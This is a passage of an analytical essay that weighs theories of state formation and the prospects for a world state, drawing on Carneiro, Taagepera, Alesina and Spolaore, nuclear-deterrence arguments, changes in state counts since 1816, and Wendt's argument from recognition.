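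They support this by comparing Hawaii and New Zealand. Polynesians with similar systems of rank settled both in the thirteenth century, and war was common in both. Hawaii, with 16,558 square kilometres, developed chiefdoms that were nearly states. New Zealand is about sixteen times as large, which gave the losers more places to go, and its societies did not come as close to statehood in roughly the same time. This is good evidence that confinement speeds up state formation, though the two island groups differ in many ways besides size.

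The Valley of Oaxaca in southern Mexico gives the most detailed picture of war building a state. *The Formation of Political Hierarchies and the Loss of Autonomy* (Marcus, 2012) describes how three centres competed there between 700 and 100 BC. Around 500 BC the leaders of one of them moved 2,000 followers to a mountaintop, Monte Albán, and began building three kilometres of defensive wall. In about 330 BC Monte Albán attacked its rival Tilcajete and burned some of its main buildings. Tilcajete doubled in size, moved its public buildings to a ridge and held out for another three centuries. It never recovered from a second attack in about 30 BC, and Monte Albán became the capital of a state with a heartland of 2,150 square kilometres.

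Marcus agrees with Carneiro about the role of war, but she thinks that rivalry between chiefs often led to war before population growth could have done so. She would replace "population pressure" with "competitive interaction" as the cause.

### What Carneiro conceded

In *Answers to Critiques*, a reply to 22 sets of comments, Carneiro (2012) admitted that war, including war for conquest, can begin without population pressure. He accepted the Apa Tani valley as an exception for now, but added that circumscription only makes a chiefdom or state more likely. He also conceded that his theory did not explain how nomads on the open steppe of Central Asia built states, though he was certain that they fought.

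He was less willing to concede Caral, an early chiefdom on the Peruvian coast where the archaeologist Jonathan Haas had found no trace of war. He suggested that sand might have buried the evidence, or that the inhabitants might have removed their fortifications after unifying the valley. He accepted that critics could count Caral against his theory until he could show this. He said even one genuine exception would damage a theory meant to cover every case.

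After these concessions, the main claim left is that only war makes independent groups merge, while geography and population affect how quickly they do. That is still a substantial claim, and Oaxaca supports it, but it is less useful for prediction because wars are common and most don't produce larger states. Chacon and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Peter Turchin and others as evidence that states emerged in many hemmed-in areas under extreme conflict. The argument over causes continues in *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, a critique of a 2025 book by Turchin, which weighs war against population pressure, new technology and moralizing religion.

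Carneiro also conceded that chiefdoms and states had broken down at least as often as they had consolidated, and he left the study of those breakdowns to others. This directly affects his forecast, because if break-ups are as frequent as mergers, the number of polities can fall only if the average merger removes more polities than the average break-up creates. His theory gives no reason to expect that this will always be the case.

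### Competitive exclusion in a closed world

In his 1978 chapter, Carneiro extended the process to the whole world through *competitive exclusion*, a principle from ecology. If two species live on the same limited resource in the same way, the one with even a slight advantage will eventually displace the other. Polities likewise compete for land and people. In his 2012 version, a chiefdom was bigger and stronger than the independent villages around it, so once one appeared, it spurred others to form, and natural selection favoured them. Large chiefdoms then had the same advantage over small ones, and large states over small states.

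States now claim nearly all the land on Earth, so a weaker state has nowhere to move, as in a closed Peruvian valley. If larger states keep their advantage, competition should continue until only one state is left.

That conclusion requires one competitor to stay ahead, and evenly matched rivals may hold each other off for a very long time. This apparently happened on Futuna, a small and very isolated Polynesian island. Chacon and colleagues cite research that found two chiefdoms there, which stayed at war for more than 500 years without either conquering the other. Carneiro, in his lecture, used Futuna as an example of an island so small that it easily became a single chiefdom of about ten villages, but there seem to have been two chiefdoms, since the island still has two traditional kingdoms, Alo and Sigave.

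Chacon and colleagues suggest that such a war can last because a hostile neighbour makes it easier for a chief to demand loyalty and labour from his own people, so he may have little to gain from a final victory. Carneiro himself described another long stalemate in the Cauca Valley of Colombia, where chiefdoms had probably existed for about a thousand years when the Spaniards arrived around 1530. There were more than 80 chiefdoms in the valley at that time. They fought mostly for revenge, and only two of them seemed close to becoming states.

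Neither case shows that a stalemate lasts forever, and Oaxaca had seemed deadlocked for three centuries before Monte Albán won. But competitive exclusion doesn't predict how long the final stage should take, and a forecast of a world state depends on that stage.

Graber's alternative explains the growth of polities mainly by population pressure rather than conquest. As people become more crowded, polities have to become larger, but neighbours who get in each other's way can combine to manage what they share instead of fighting. If so, the world could unify without a global war.

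The twentieth century is a difficult case for this theory, too, because the world's population almost quadrupled while the average nation grew only modestly. The theory survives if the League of Nations and the UN count as steps towards unification, as Graber suggested they might, but it then needs an independent measure of how much unification they have produced. Population growth has also been slowing for decades. If population levels off, the pressure will stop rising long before most of the projected dates for a world state.

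One of Carneiro's critics offered the UN as an example of states joining together peacefully. Carneiro replied that it was only a few decades old and asked how many wars it had averted.

### Whether conquest can finish the job

In his lecture, Carneiro left open how the last polities would merge. The strong might go on defeating the weak, or states might surrender their sovereignty by some new process, in a higher interest. In the interview published with the lecture, he ruled out voluntary surrender: "Societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty." He repeated this claim in 2012 for polities of all sizes, from tiny hamlets to huge empires. He did not count submission under threat as voluntary. The Inca, for example, tried persuasion before force, but kept their army ready while they did so.

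States can unite without military coercion, as when East Germany's freely elected parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany. But such unions are rare, and the two Germanies had been one country within living memory. No great power has ever merged into another this way.

If Carneiro is right about great powers, a world state would require somebody to conquer them, and several have nuclear weapons. Suppose that taking over a rival would be worth 1 unit to the attacker, and that losing its own cities in retaliation would be a loss of 1,000 units. The attack is worth making only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 in 1,001. No government could be that confident of avoiding retaliation from a country with missiles on submarines.

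These numbers are invented, but they show how the problem differs from the one Monte Albán faced. Monte Albán could attack, fail to finish the war and try again three centuries later. For most of history, a strong state starting a war of conquest risked its army and perhaps its rulers' power. It now risks losing most of its population within hours, even if it is much stronger than its victim. Size still helps in many ways, but it no longer gives the advantage that competitive exclusion requires.

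Nine states have nuclear weapons. They could still absorb weaker neighbours that no other nuclear power protects, so conquest could reduce the number of polities a good deal further. It would then stop at several nuclear-armed blocs rather than a single state. The historical counts of polities can't rule out this outcome.

The nuclear barrier depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so a state that could destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's weapons could get past it. Nuclear weapons also don't stop a state from falling apart. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with its arsenal intact, although that added to the number of states. And conquest would be hard to complete even without nuclear weapons. Carneiro said that supporters of the Iraq war had failed to see the difference between overwhelming a country and pacifying it, which is the problem Coosa had with its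 subject chiefs.

### Nuclear weapons as a reason to unite

Some theorists, however, have argued that nuclear weapons will eventually cause the state as we know it to give way to something larger. Wendt credits John Herz (1957) with the first clear realist version of this argument, and says that Daniel Deudney later made it systematic under the name "nuclear one-worldism".

The argument starts from Thomas Hobbes's case for having a state. Without a government, even a weak person can kill a strong one, so everyone is in danger and has an interest in obeying a common power. Hobbes did not apply this reasoning to states, because a state was much harder to destroy than a person was to kill. People could live fairly safely within a state even if no higher power kept the peace between governments.

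Deudney argues that how large a state must be to protect its people depends on how destructive weapons are. The usual example is gunpowder and artillery, which helped kings in late medieval Europe defeat feudal lords. The larger territorial states that resulted provided security well for several centuries, but nuclear missiles can now cross any border and destroy a state in a single blow. Deudney compares states to eggs, whereas international relations theorists used to compare them to billiard balls, which collide without breaking. If states are now as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, they have the same reason to accept a common power, and that power would have to cover the whole world.

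Deudney considers such a union probable but not inevitable, for two reasons. First, in his theory the pressure comes from new technology, which arises outside the system of states and might have developed differently. Second, even if a larger unit would now provide better security, nothing guarantees that anyone will build it. Feudal lords gave way because kings with cannon defeated them, not because larger kingdoms were more efficient, and nuclear deterrence blocks such conquest. Wendt responds to the first reason that arms races make technological change part of the system, but he agrees that material danger alone would not make a world state inevitable.

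Wendt bases this on two objections from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who examined what he called the "Nuclear World Government Argument" in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). As Wendt reports it, the first objection is that states with nuclear weapons differ from Hobbes's individuals. A person who kills a sleeping neighbour may get away with it, but a state that launches a nuclear attack can't expect to survive the retaliation. Credible threats of retaliation will therefore deter governments that are not suicidal. Anarchy then remains bearable, and states may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

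The other objection is about how a common power could start. Hobbes was explaining why people should obey an existing government, but explaining why anyone should help create one is much harder. Even if all states would be safer under a world authority, the first state to submit would give up its defences before anything existed to protect it. Once the authority exists, joining it is reasonable because it can make the other states keep their word. Wendt adds that the authority's own soldiers and police would be armed and would have the same problem trusting each other.

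A small example shows how the two objections work together. Suppose two states each value a working union at 3 and the present stand-off at 2. If one disarms to join and the other stays armed, the first gets 0 and the second gets 2.5. Each would prefer to join if it were sure the other would too. But joining has the higher expected value only if the chance that the other will join is above 80 percent, and rival great powers rarely trust each other that much.

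If the stand-off became more dangerous, and each state valued it at 1 instead of 2, the required chance would fall to 67 percent. In this sense, Herz and Deudney are right that danger pushes states towards union. Successful deterrence has the opposite effect because it keeps the stand-off tolerable and the required trust high. If staying armed alone were worth more than 3, because it let one state dominate the other, no amount of trust would be enough.

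### Craig on whether deterrence can last

Kavka's first objection depends on deterrence continuing to work. According to the annotated list *New and Notable Publications*, the historian Campbell Craig argues in his 2003 book *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* that deterrence must eventually fail and that only a world government strong enough to provide security can prevent a nuclear holocaust.

The long projections make this worry more serious, because if conquest is impossible and unification takes two millennia, the risk of nuclear war accumulates over that time. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war for a century would be about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 90 percent for a century but only 14 percent for two thousand years, which is roughly how long the constant-rate curves take to reach a single state. Nobody knows the real risk, and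 it need not stay constant, but it would have to keep falling for deterrence to last indefinitely.

Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019) compares a world state with the system of mutual restraints that Deudney now prefers, which would rely on an internal balance of power and strong arms control institutions. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney had limited such a union to the most extreme threats to humanity, because he feared a powerful central government as well as anarchy. Craig argues that only a world state would solve the nuclear dilemma, and that states would refuse Deudney's alternative.

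A government that gives up its warheads will want to be certain that no rival has hidden any, and a union without superior force can't do much about a rival that has. A world state could force that rival to disarm, so Craig has a good case that a world state, once it existed, would offer more reliable protection than a union.

If states would refuse a limited union, they seem at least as likely to refuse a world state, which would take more power from them. A failure of deterrence might change their minds if enough of them survived to negotiate.

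## Why empires broke up and the number of states rose again

Carneiro left the breakdown of states for others to study, but a smooth curve through five thousand years of history doesn't show the centuries in which the world became less united. The world has also become less united since the 1920s, and anyone who expects a world state has to explain why.

### Jumps and collapses

Taagepera measured the areas of large polities on historical maps and found that the record size rose in three jumps. The unification of Egypt around 3000 BC created a state of about 250,000 square kilometres. Hardly any earlier polity had exceeded 10,000. No state grew beyond 1.1 million for more than two thousand years after that. Then the Persian Empire reached 5.5 million around 500 BC, and the largest state has never since been smaller than 2.3 million. The last jump came with the European colonial empires after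 1600. The British Empire covered 35 million square kilometres in 1925, about a quarter of all land outside Antarctica, and the effective number of states by area fell to 9, its lowest ever.

Taagepera attributes the Persian jump to better administration. Relay stations carried messages quickly across the empire, and the kings learned to give provincial governors real power without letting them become independent princes. China later split authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. Taagepera credits the compass and the telegraph for the European jump, though he isn't certain it was a separate jump.

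The size of the largest state often fell between these advances. In the late twelfth century the largest state in the world was the Jurchen empire in northern China, which had less than half the area of Persia seventeen centuries earlier. The Mongols then conquered 24 million square kilometres, and their empire fell apart within a century.

Empires have grown larger over time but not more durable. Taagepera measured how long each large polity kept more than half of its peak area. The median was 130 years and did not change over five thousand years. Only about 25 large polities have passed two centuries by this measure, and just two of those, China and Russia, still exist. Polities that expanded quickly also tended to shrink sooner. So even if the trend in size did produce a world state, this record gives little reason to expect it to last. Having no foreign enemies might not preserve it,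 because empires have often broken up from internal causes.

In *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues call growth an "upward sweep" when the largest polity roughly doubles the old record and the new scale becomes normal, and a "surge" when sizes fall back to the old norm. They count five upward sweeps in the network of states that spread out from Mesopotamia and Egypt: the Akkadian and Egyptian, the West Asian and Mediterranean, the Islamic, the Mongol, and the modern European.

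The Islamic and Mongol cases look more like surges by this definition. The Caliphate reached 11 million square kilometres, but no state was close to that size in the late twelfth century, and another trough followed the Mongols. Even the modern sweep is doubtful if we look only at the largest state in each period. Russia, the largest today, has about half the area of the British Empire and is smaller than the Mongol Empire was. However, a group of fairly large states has lasted. Taagepera notes that six of the fifteen largest polities in history exist today: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia.

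### How long empires and states systems last

The political scientist David Wilkinson studied how whole regions were organized over the same history. A *states system* is a set of interacting states, none of which can dominate all the others. A *universal empire* has absorbed all the significant states in its system, though none has covered the Earth. Chase-Dunn reports that Wilkinson found about 23 universal empires, which lasted around 200 years on average, and 32 states systems. The 15 states systems that Wilkinson could date lasted about 380 years on average, with a range of 60 to 1,748 years.

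States systems therefore seem to last nearly twice as long, but much of the difference comes from one case. Wilkinson dates the present system from the end of Rome's universal empire in AD 235 and counts it as 1,748 years long. The other fourteen average about 280 years. The 17 systems he could not date might also change the result.

Chase-Dunn objects that Wilkinson divided a continuum into two categories. Power can be concentrated in one empire, shared between two, divided among one large empire and several small neighbours, or scattered among many roughly equal states. Wilkinson counted anything short of complete conquest as a states system. Chase-Dunn suspects that several of Wilkinson's 32 systems were one or two big empires with smaller neighbours. If these had their own category, there would be fewer true states systems, and their average life would probably be shorter. The present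 system would then look more exceptional than Wilkinson suggested.

The objection affects the averages more than the overall pattern, in which states systems and empires alternate. Wilkinson concluded that a universal empire usually replaces a states system in the end, but that most of those systems later return. This partly supports Carneiro, because competition among states did often end with one winner. But unification usually didn't last, even though the winner had eliminated all its serious rivals.

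Wilkinson also lists conditions that help states systems survive: an open frontier, mobile populations, cultural variety, and weapons that are cheap and favour the defender. The modern world has lost its open frontier, which should make unification easier, but it still has much cultural variety. Nuclear weapons are not cheap, but they protect a state from conquest better than any fortress did.

### Why Qin succeeded and Napoleon failed

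States can resist conquest by *balancing*, or arming or allying against whoever threatens to dominate the rest. Wilkinson called the conqueror's usual method a "duck shoot", in which the strongest state attacks the others one at a time and avoids fighting on too many fronts. The defence is a grand alliance, in which the remaining powers help whichever one is under attack. But each has a reason to stay out, because fighting is expensive and the danger may still seem far away.

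In China, one state succeeded in conquering its rivals one by one. By the third century BC seven major states were left, and Qin, on the western edge, was the strongest. The others allied against it several times, but Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals. It then conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the last to fall, had stood aside while Qin destroyed the rest.

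Qin had other advantages besides diplomacy. Taagepera mentions light cavalry, an innovation that had helped enlarge states in the Middle East four centuries earlier. Qin's position also helped, because a state on the edge of a system has fewer neighbours to guard against. *Uneven Political Development* (Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) reports that states from outside the core of their system probably produced 13 of the 22 upward sweeps it examined.

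No state since Rome has united Europe as Qin united China. In *Europe and Its Empires*, Marks (2011) looked for polities that covered at least a fifth of western Europe, and found only those of Rome, the Franks, Napoleon and Hitler, plus the European Union. None existed for almost a thousand years before Napoleon. The Habsburg emperor Charles V came closest in the sixteenth century, mainly by inheritance. Napoleon and Hitler each defeated several powers in turn, as Qin had done, but both were still at war with Britain when they invaded Russia, and a coalition eventually overwhelmed each of them.

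Qin's neighbours also tried balancing, so it can't explain the difference. On Wilkinson's account, European states had learned to treat an attack on one great power as a reason for general war, a habit supposedly unique to modern Europe. In *Global State Formation In World Historical Perspective*, Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues (2007) doubt that it was unique, because the city-states of ancient Sumer had similar institutions.

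Chase-Dunn's explanation is economic. The Netherlands, Britain and the United States, which he regards as the leading capitalist powers of their times, made their money from production, trade and investment abroad. Their investors could move capital from one country to another, and a single empire could have stopped them. These states therefore fought to preserve the system of separate states, whereas in ancient China the strongest state tried to abolish it. This explanation fits the wars against Napoleon and Hitler well, but it explains less about the centuries before capitalism, when Europe was also divided.

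For those centuries, taxation is probably more important. According to Marks, Rome took about a quarter of each harvest, which required accurate land records and a way of finding individual peasants. None of the smaller states that followed could reproduce this system. The Frankish kings lived on tolls, fines, the produce of their own lands and annual plundering expeditions, and they rewarded their nobles with land that the nobles' families then kept. A would-be emperor in medieval Europe had no working administration to take over. In China, as the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein argued, a weakened imperial structure survived the fall of the ancient empire. This helps explain why China reunited so often, but it can't explain Qin's original conquest, which came before there was any empire to inherit.

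Balancing can fail, so a system of states that has survived for centuries can still end. But Qin's method depended on conquering its rivals one at a time, and a state with nuclear weapons can make conquering it too dangerous even without a grand alliance.

### What a larger country costs its people

Conquest explains how empires formed better than why people later chose to leave them. In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, the economists Alesina and Spolaore (1997) treated the size of countries as a trade-off. Much of what a government does costs about the same however many people it serves, so taxpayers in a large country each pay less for it. But a large country also has more people who dislike its laws, official language or foreign policy and have to live with them anyway.

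*The number and size of nations revisited* (Radax 2009) sets out a model in which the world is a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. A person's position on the line represents both where they live and what they want from a government. Each country has one government at its midpoint, which costs k to run. A government at a person's own position would give them a benefit of g, and the benefit falls by ga for each unit of distance between them.

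If N equal countries divide the line, each has a length of 1/N, and the average person is 1/(4N) away from the government. The total cost to everyone is

C = ga/(4N) + kN

More countries reduce the first term, because governments are closer to what people want, but increase the second, because there are more governments to pay for. The total is lowest when

N = ½ √(ga/k)

If ga/k is 400, the efficient number of countries is 10. The total cost is ga/4 + k with one country and ga/8 + 2k with two, so one country beats two only when ga/k is below 8. Moving from ten countries to one would therefore require the ratio to fall to a fiftieth of its original value. Either people would have to care much less about their differences, or government would have to become far more expensive. AI might make government cheaper, which on its own would raise the efficient number of countries.

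When people in this model can vote on borders, they create more countries than is efficient. The stable number is √(ga/2k), or about 14 instead of 10. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, explains why with a simpler world of three equal regions. Each region would pay 3 in taxes for its own government or 1 for a share in a common one. In a union, the central region gets the policies it wants, while the northern and southern regions each suffer a loss worth 2.5. The union saves 6 in taxes and causes 5 in discontent, a net gain overall. But the north and the south each save only 2, which is less than they lose, so two-thirds of the voters would choose to leave.

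The centre could solve this by paying each of the others 0.75 to stay, which would leave all three regions better off. But the outer regions may not believe the promise, because payments are easier to cancel than borders are to change. Spolaore's example of a solution is Bolzano, a German-speaking province whose autonomy Italy guaranteed in a 1971 treaty with Austria. A world state would have no foreign country to sign such a treaty with.

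Rulers who can ignore their subjects' discontent tend to make countries too big, because a larger territory brings them more tax revenue. This is why Alesina and Spolaore conclude that democratization leads to secession. If they are right, the more a world government had to answer to its citizens, the harder it would be to hold together.

Free trade also favours small countries. High tariffs limit a country largely to its home market, but with open trade even a small country can sell to the whole world. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) points out that Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, had the world's highest income per person in 2000. In this theory, the growth of world trade removes one of the main reasons for belonging to a large country, although people often take it as a sign that the world is uniting.

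### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission from the basic model is war. Countries in it cannot take land by force and need no protection from their neighbours, so it leaves out Carneiro's whole explanation. Alesina and Spolaore added conflict in later work. In Spolaore's summary, danger makes large countries more attractive because defence costs less per person when more people share it, and a safer world encourages countries to break up. He traces the idea back to the Roman historian Sallust, who thought fear of Carthage had held the Roman republic together.

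A world state would have no foreign enemies, so its regions would lose one of the best reasons for staying together. But if they separated, they would become possible enemies again and would have to pay for armies. That would discourage them less if they expected a peaceful separation, as the Czechs and Slovaks correctly did in 1993.

Radax lists other problems with the model. All its countries are the same size, whereas real ones range from Tuvalu to India. A person's opinions depend entirely on location, which rules out isolated minorities. Borders adjust smoothly, whereas real borders are so hard to change that they usually move in sudden large steps. When Radax replaced the even spread of people with other distributions, the finding that democracy produces too many countries held only in exceptional cases.

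Nobody can measure ga/k for the real world, so we can't use the model to determine whether the efficient number of countries is 1 or 200. It does show that economies of scale alone are not an argument for a world state, because the harm from disagreement also grows with a country's size.

Marks describes a similar tension, between scale and community, but he treats people's attachments as something governments can change. Communities are easier to govern because their members make sacrifices for each other, but hard to combine with others because they resent rule by outsiders. He says empires have dealt with this by letting communities govern themselves in return for taxes and troops, persuading them to adopt the empire's identity, or destroying them.

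An empire can grow fast by letting its subjects govern themselves under their existing rulers, but those rulers can then defect. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, Capua, the second city of Italy, went over to him on condition that no Carthaginian would have authority over its citizens. Rome took five years to get it back. The chief of Coosa, in what is now the US state of Georgia, had the same problem with his subordinates in the sixteenth century.

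Rome eventually reduced the problem through assimilation. Its Italian allies fought a war to obtain Roman citizenship, and Rome granted it even though it won. By AD 212, Rome had extended citizenship across the empire. In the economic model's terms, this lowered ga, the loss people suffer from being far from the government, which suggests that ga need not stay high forever.

Modern states did the same on a smaller scale, using schools, armies, national laws and a common language to turn mixed populations into nations, which then resisted foreign rule much more fiercely. Marks thinks this is why Napoleon's and Hitler's empires were so brief. Nationalism gave them powerful armies but also made the conquered peoples hate them. Workers in German aircraft factories were four times as productive as those in occupied France. Nazi-ruled Europe had produced more than the United States before the war,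 but its total output then fell. Conquering a nation no longer gave full use of its resources. Wendt believes that a world state would have to accommodate nationalism instead of overcoming it, but any conqueror would find that difficult.

### The number of states since 1816

How the number of states has changed since 1816 depends on which states are counted. A list limited to countries where Britain and France kept diplomatic missions starts with about two dozen in 1816 and grows through most of the next two centuries. That growth is misleading because the list leaves out many independent states in Africa and Asia that European empires later conquered.

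*Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) uses a broader list of states compiled by Butcher and Griffiths. The number of states on that list fell from 125 in 1820 to 54 on the eve of the First World War, then rose to more than 190. The nineteenth century fits Carneiro's trend very well, since colonial conquest overseas and the unification of Germany and Italy reduced the number of states, but the twentieth century more than reversed that decline.

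Most of the increase came from the end of the colonial empires after 1945. More states formed after the collapse of communism. Fifteen states replaced the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia eventually became six UN members (plus Kosovo, whose status is disputed), and Czechoslovakia became two. Eritrea, Namibia and Timor-Leste also gained independence, while the unifications of Germany and Yemen each reduced the total by one.

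The number of states has almost stopped rising. Alesina and colleagues count UN members plus the Vatican and Taiwan, which gives 76 countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002. By that rule there were still 193 in 2005, the figure Carneiro gave in his lecture. Montenegro joined the UN in 2006 and South Sudan in 2011, so the same rule now gives 195. States have not begun merging in large numbers, and the period of frequent break-ups seems to be over, at least for now.

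Falling trade costs alone don't obviously explain why the number of states first fell and then rose. Trade grew from about 2 percent of world output in 1820 to 8 percent a century later, while states became fewer. It then grew from 5 percent between the wars to over 20 percent by 2010, while states became more numerous. Gancia and colleagues suggest that borders became more costly as trade expanded, and that governments reduced this cost in two ways. At first it was cheaper to remove borders by building larger countries and empires. Later there was enough trade to justify paying for a second level of government, an international union that sets common rules for markets. Once the union set those rules, countries could be small enough to suit their own people.

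They find some support for this in data since 1870. Increases in trade predict territorial expansion before international unions existed but not afterwards, and countries that join such unions tend to lose territory. These are correlations, and decolonization had other causes, including nationalist movements and the exhaustion of the European powers after 1945. But the theory explains why international organizations and small states multiplied at the same time, which a simple trend towards unification does not.

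### Whether international organizations make up for it

If organizations such as the European Union are early forms of larger polities, then counting only sovereign states underestimates how united the world is. The EU, the best candidate, grew from six members to 28 without conquest. Its courts can overrule national laws, and it is the only large polity in western European history that Marks does not trace to organized violence.

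The European Union is a very unusual polity. Marks describes a union that taxes little, redistributes less, and decides by consensus or large majorities. When he wrote, it had about 30,000 administrators, roughly as many as the late Roman Empire. Above all, it doesn't try to control organized force and relies on its member states to carry out their legal obligations, so it isn't a state by Weber's definition. Nor has it been moving clearly towards becoming one.

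Brexit showed how much independence EU members had kept. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left in January 2020, after long negotiations but no threat of force. It had remained sovereign as a member, with its own parliament, courts, currency and army, so it could resume the powers it had shared. Marks's point about Rome applies here too: a union that accommodates its members leaves them able to go. The other 27 members stayed, and several countries are still trying to join, so Brexit is poor evidence that the EU is dissolving.

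More recent withdrawals are similar. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger formed their own confederation in 2024 and left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and that month President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 other international bodies, including the UN climate convention. Most countries remain in most organizations, and withdrawals are few compared with the growth in membership since 1945. But the United States, the most powerful member of the system of global rules, could leave large parts of it by giving notice, and no one had the authority to stop it.

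International organizations therefore offset the break-up of empires much more in trade and regulation than in military power. If Gancia and colleagues are right, the break-up of empires and the growth of these organizations are connected, and a world of many small states under common market rules could be stable. This would be a kind of unification, but not a world state or a singleton.

### Whether the break-ups hide a longer trend

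Chase-Dunn and colleagues accept that decolonization increased the number of states, but they say it has only "somewhat masked" the long trend towards larger polities. As evidence that the trend continues, they cite the increasing size of the leading state, from the Netherlands to Britain to the United States, and the spread of international political organizations since the Napoleonic Wars.

The sequence of leading states is weak evidence for a trend toward a world state. It has only three members, and they increase in size only if we leave out their colonies. The British Empire covered 35 million square kilometres in 1925, while the United States covers fewer than 10 million. Chase-Dunn would reply that the relevant measure is the size of the leader's home economy relative to the world market, which did grow. But growth in that measure doesn't show that polities are getting larger, because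 a state can have an enormous economy without governing other countries.

The break-up of the empires dispersed land and people among more states. The effective number of states is a fairer test of this than a simple count, because new islands and microstates hardly change it. It rose from 9 in 1925 to 24 in 1995 by area, and has roughly tripled by population since the nineteenth century.

Whether the break-up of empires departed from the long trend depends on whether we measure states by area or population. Taagepera's curve for area gives an effective number of about 34 states for 1925 and 29 for 1995. The world was far more concentrated than this in 1925, and by 1995 it had returned to slightly below the curve. The defence therefore holds up well by area, and the anomaly was the height of the British Empire. (Canada and Australia, which account for much of the empire's territory, were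 largely governing themselves by then.) The defence fails by population, because there was no lasting decline in the effective number of states after about AD 100 for the break-ups to mask.

Even the favourable result for area is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trend is so slow and the variation around it so large. If the effective number stayed at 24, it would remain within a factor of ten of Taagepera's curve, as all his historical values do, until about AD 3300. Until then, the data could not disprove the claim that the fragmentation was temporary.

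## Wendt's argument from the struggle for recognition

The break-up of the European empires created many new states, which is a problem for anyone who predicts a world state because the number of states has been falling. Wendt counts it as evidence for his own view. He thinks people unite permanently only when the larger state recognizes them as equals. Colonial subjects had never had that recognition, so they had to win it before they could willingly join a larger state. A century in which the number of states grew could therefore be a step towards a world state. Whether this explanation is more than ad hoc depends on what recognition is and why people would keep struggling for it.

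### What recognition is

Recognizing someone, in this sense, means treating them as a subject with legitimate standing. That standing limits what others may do to them, and anyone who oversteps the limits owes them a reason. A slave, or an enemy in a war of all against all, has no such standing, so others may kill them as they see fit.

Wendt distinguishes legal recognition, which he calls "thin", from esteem, which he calls "thick". A person or group with legal recognition counts as an independent subject within a community of law and has rights that everybody must respect and somebody can enforce. Esteem means being thought clever or virtuous, for example. A state cannot make people admire each other, so Wendt builds his argument on legal recognition alone. People in a world state would still compete for esteem.

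Safety is one reason to want recognition. Wendt, following Hegel, adds that people need it because their identities depend on others. Nobody can be a teacher without students or a citizen without fellow citizens, and he thinks being a subject at all also requires other people. He ranks the desire for recognition equally with the desire for physical safety. His evidence is that people risk their lives in wars and revolutions, which would be strange if survival always came first. This is suggestive, but soldiers also fight because the state conscripts them or because they won't desert their friends.

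### The master and the slave

Recognizing others means accepting limits on oneself, so the most attractive arrangement might be to receive recognition and give none. Hegel's example is a master who forces a slave to acknowledge him. Wendt gives two reasons why this can't last. First, the slave resents it, so the master has to keep spending resources on guarding and punishing him. Second, as Hegel argued, the master doesn't get what he wanted, because acknowledgement is worth little when it comes from somebody he regards as an extension of himself. Only a free person could give him the recognition he wants, so he would have to free the slave to get it from him.

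Milder inequalities have a weaker form of the same defect. French peasants before the Revolution, for instance, had some legal standing but less than nobles.

Many unequal societies have nevertheless lasted for centuries. Wendt explains this by fear of death, by upbringing that teaches people they deserve no better, by the difficulty of organizing a revolt, and by the state's power to punish one. He concludes that people in these societies wanted recognition all along but lacked the opportunity to seek it. This makes the premise hard to test, because a revolt counts as evidence that slaves wanted recognition, while the absence of one can be explained by saying they didn't dare show the desire or didn't know they had it.

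The claim about the master is even weaker. A slaveholder got his standing from other slaveholders, not from his slaves. Slavery in the United States ended through a civil war, not because the masters found it unsatisfying. Unequal recognition may well take a lot of effort to maintain, but the example does not show that those on top will tire of it, as Wendt's later account of the great powers requires.

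### Why cost and fear are not enough

Wendt accepts Kavka's point that states might prefer a nuclear stand-off to a world state even if a world state would be safer for all of them. He traces the difficulty to Hobbes's assumption that people remain the same self-interested calculators after they form a state, and that only the penalties they face change. Wendt doubts that penalties and self-interest alone can hold a state together, because its members also have to think of themselves as a "we" whose decisions override their private judgement. An argument for a world state must therefore explain how that "we" could grow to include foreigners.

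When two people recognize each other, each becomes part of how the other understands himself, so they gain a common identity while remaining different people. Hegel used this to explain how individuals come to form a state, but he stopped there because he regarded states as self-sufficient. Wendt extends the explanation to relations between states and argues that recognition will lead them to form a world state.

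The extension depends on group membership. An enemy army may kill people just because they belong to the other side, so nobody is fully recognized while foreign states keep the right to make war. Wendt concludes that sovereignty is a form of unequal recognition, since a state must answer to its own citizens for killing them, but not to foreigners.

In Wendt's account, states want other states to recognize them, though many would rather not recognize others in return. He does not claim that they want a world state. Anarchy pushes their struggle for recognition towards union because it allows states to pursue recognition by war and drives arms races that make war more destructive. Each of his stages keeps the harm from the struggle bearable for a while.

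### From a war of all against all to collective security

Wendt describes the stages as solutions to a series of theoretical problems, not as periods of history, and admits that few real systems match any of them exactly.

| Stage | Who recognizes whom | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nobody recognizes anybody | Conquest |
| Society of states | States recognize each other | Limited war |
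| World society | States also recognize each other's citizens | An aggressor attacks and nobody has to help |
| Collective security | The same, with a duty to defend one another | A state withdraws its promise |
| World state | Everyone, with an authority to enforce it | Crime and temporary secession |

In a *system of states*, each state regards the others as enemies without rights. If one is much stronger, it conquers its neighbour and moves on to the next, as in Carneiro's account. Wendt argues that if it conquered everyone, the conquered would revolt until the empire broke up and anarchy returned, unless the conqueror granted them equal standing. Granting it would create a world state at once, without the stages in between. He says that even an Axis conquest of the whole world in the 1940s would have led to one of these two outcomes.

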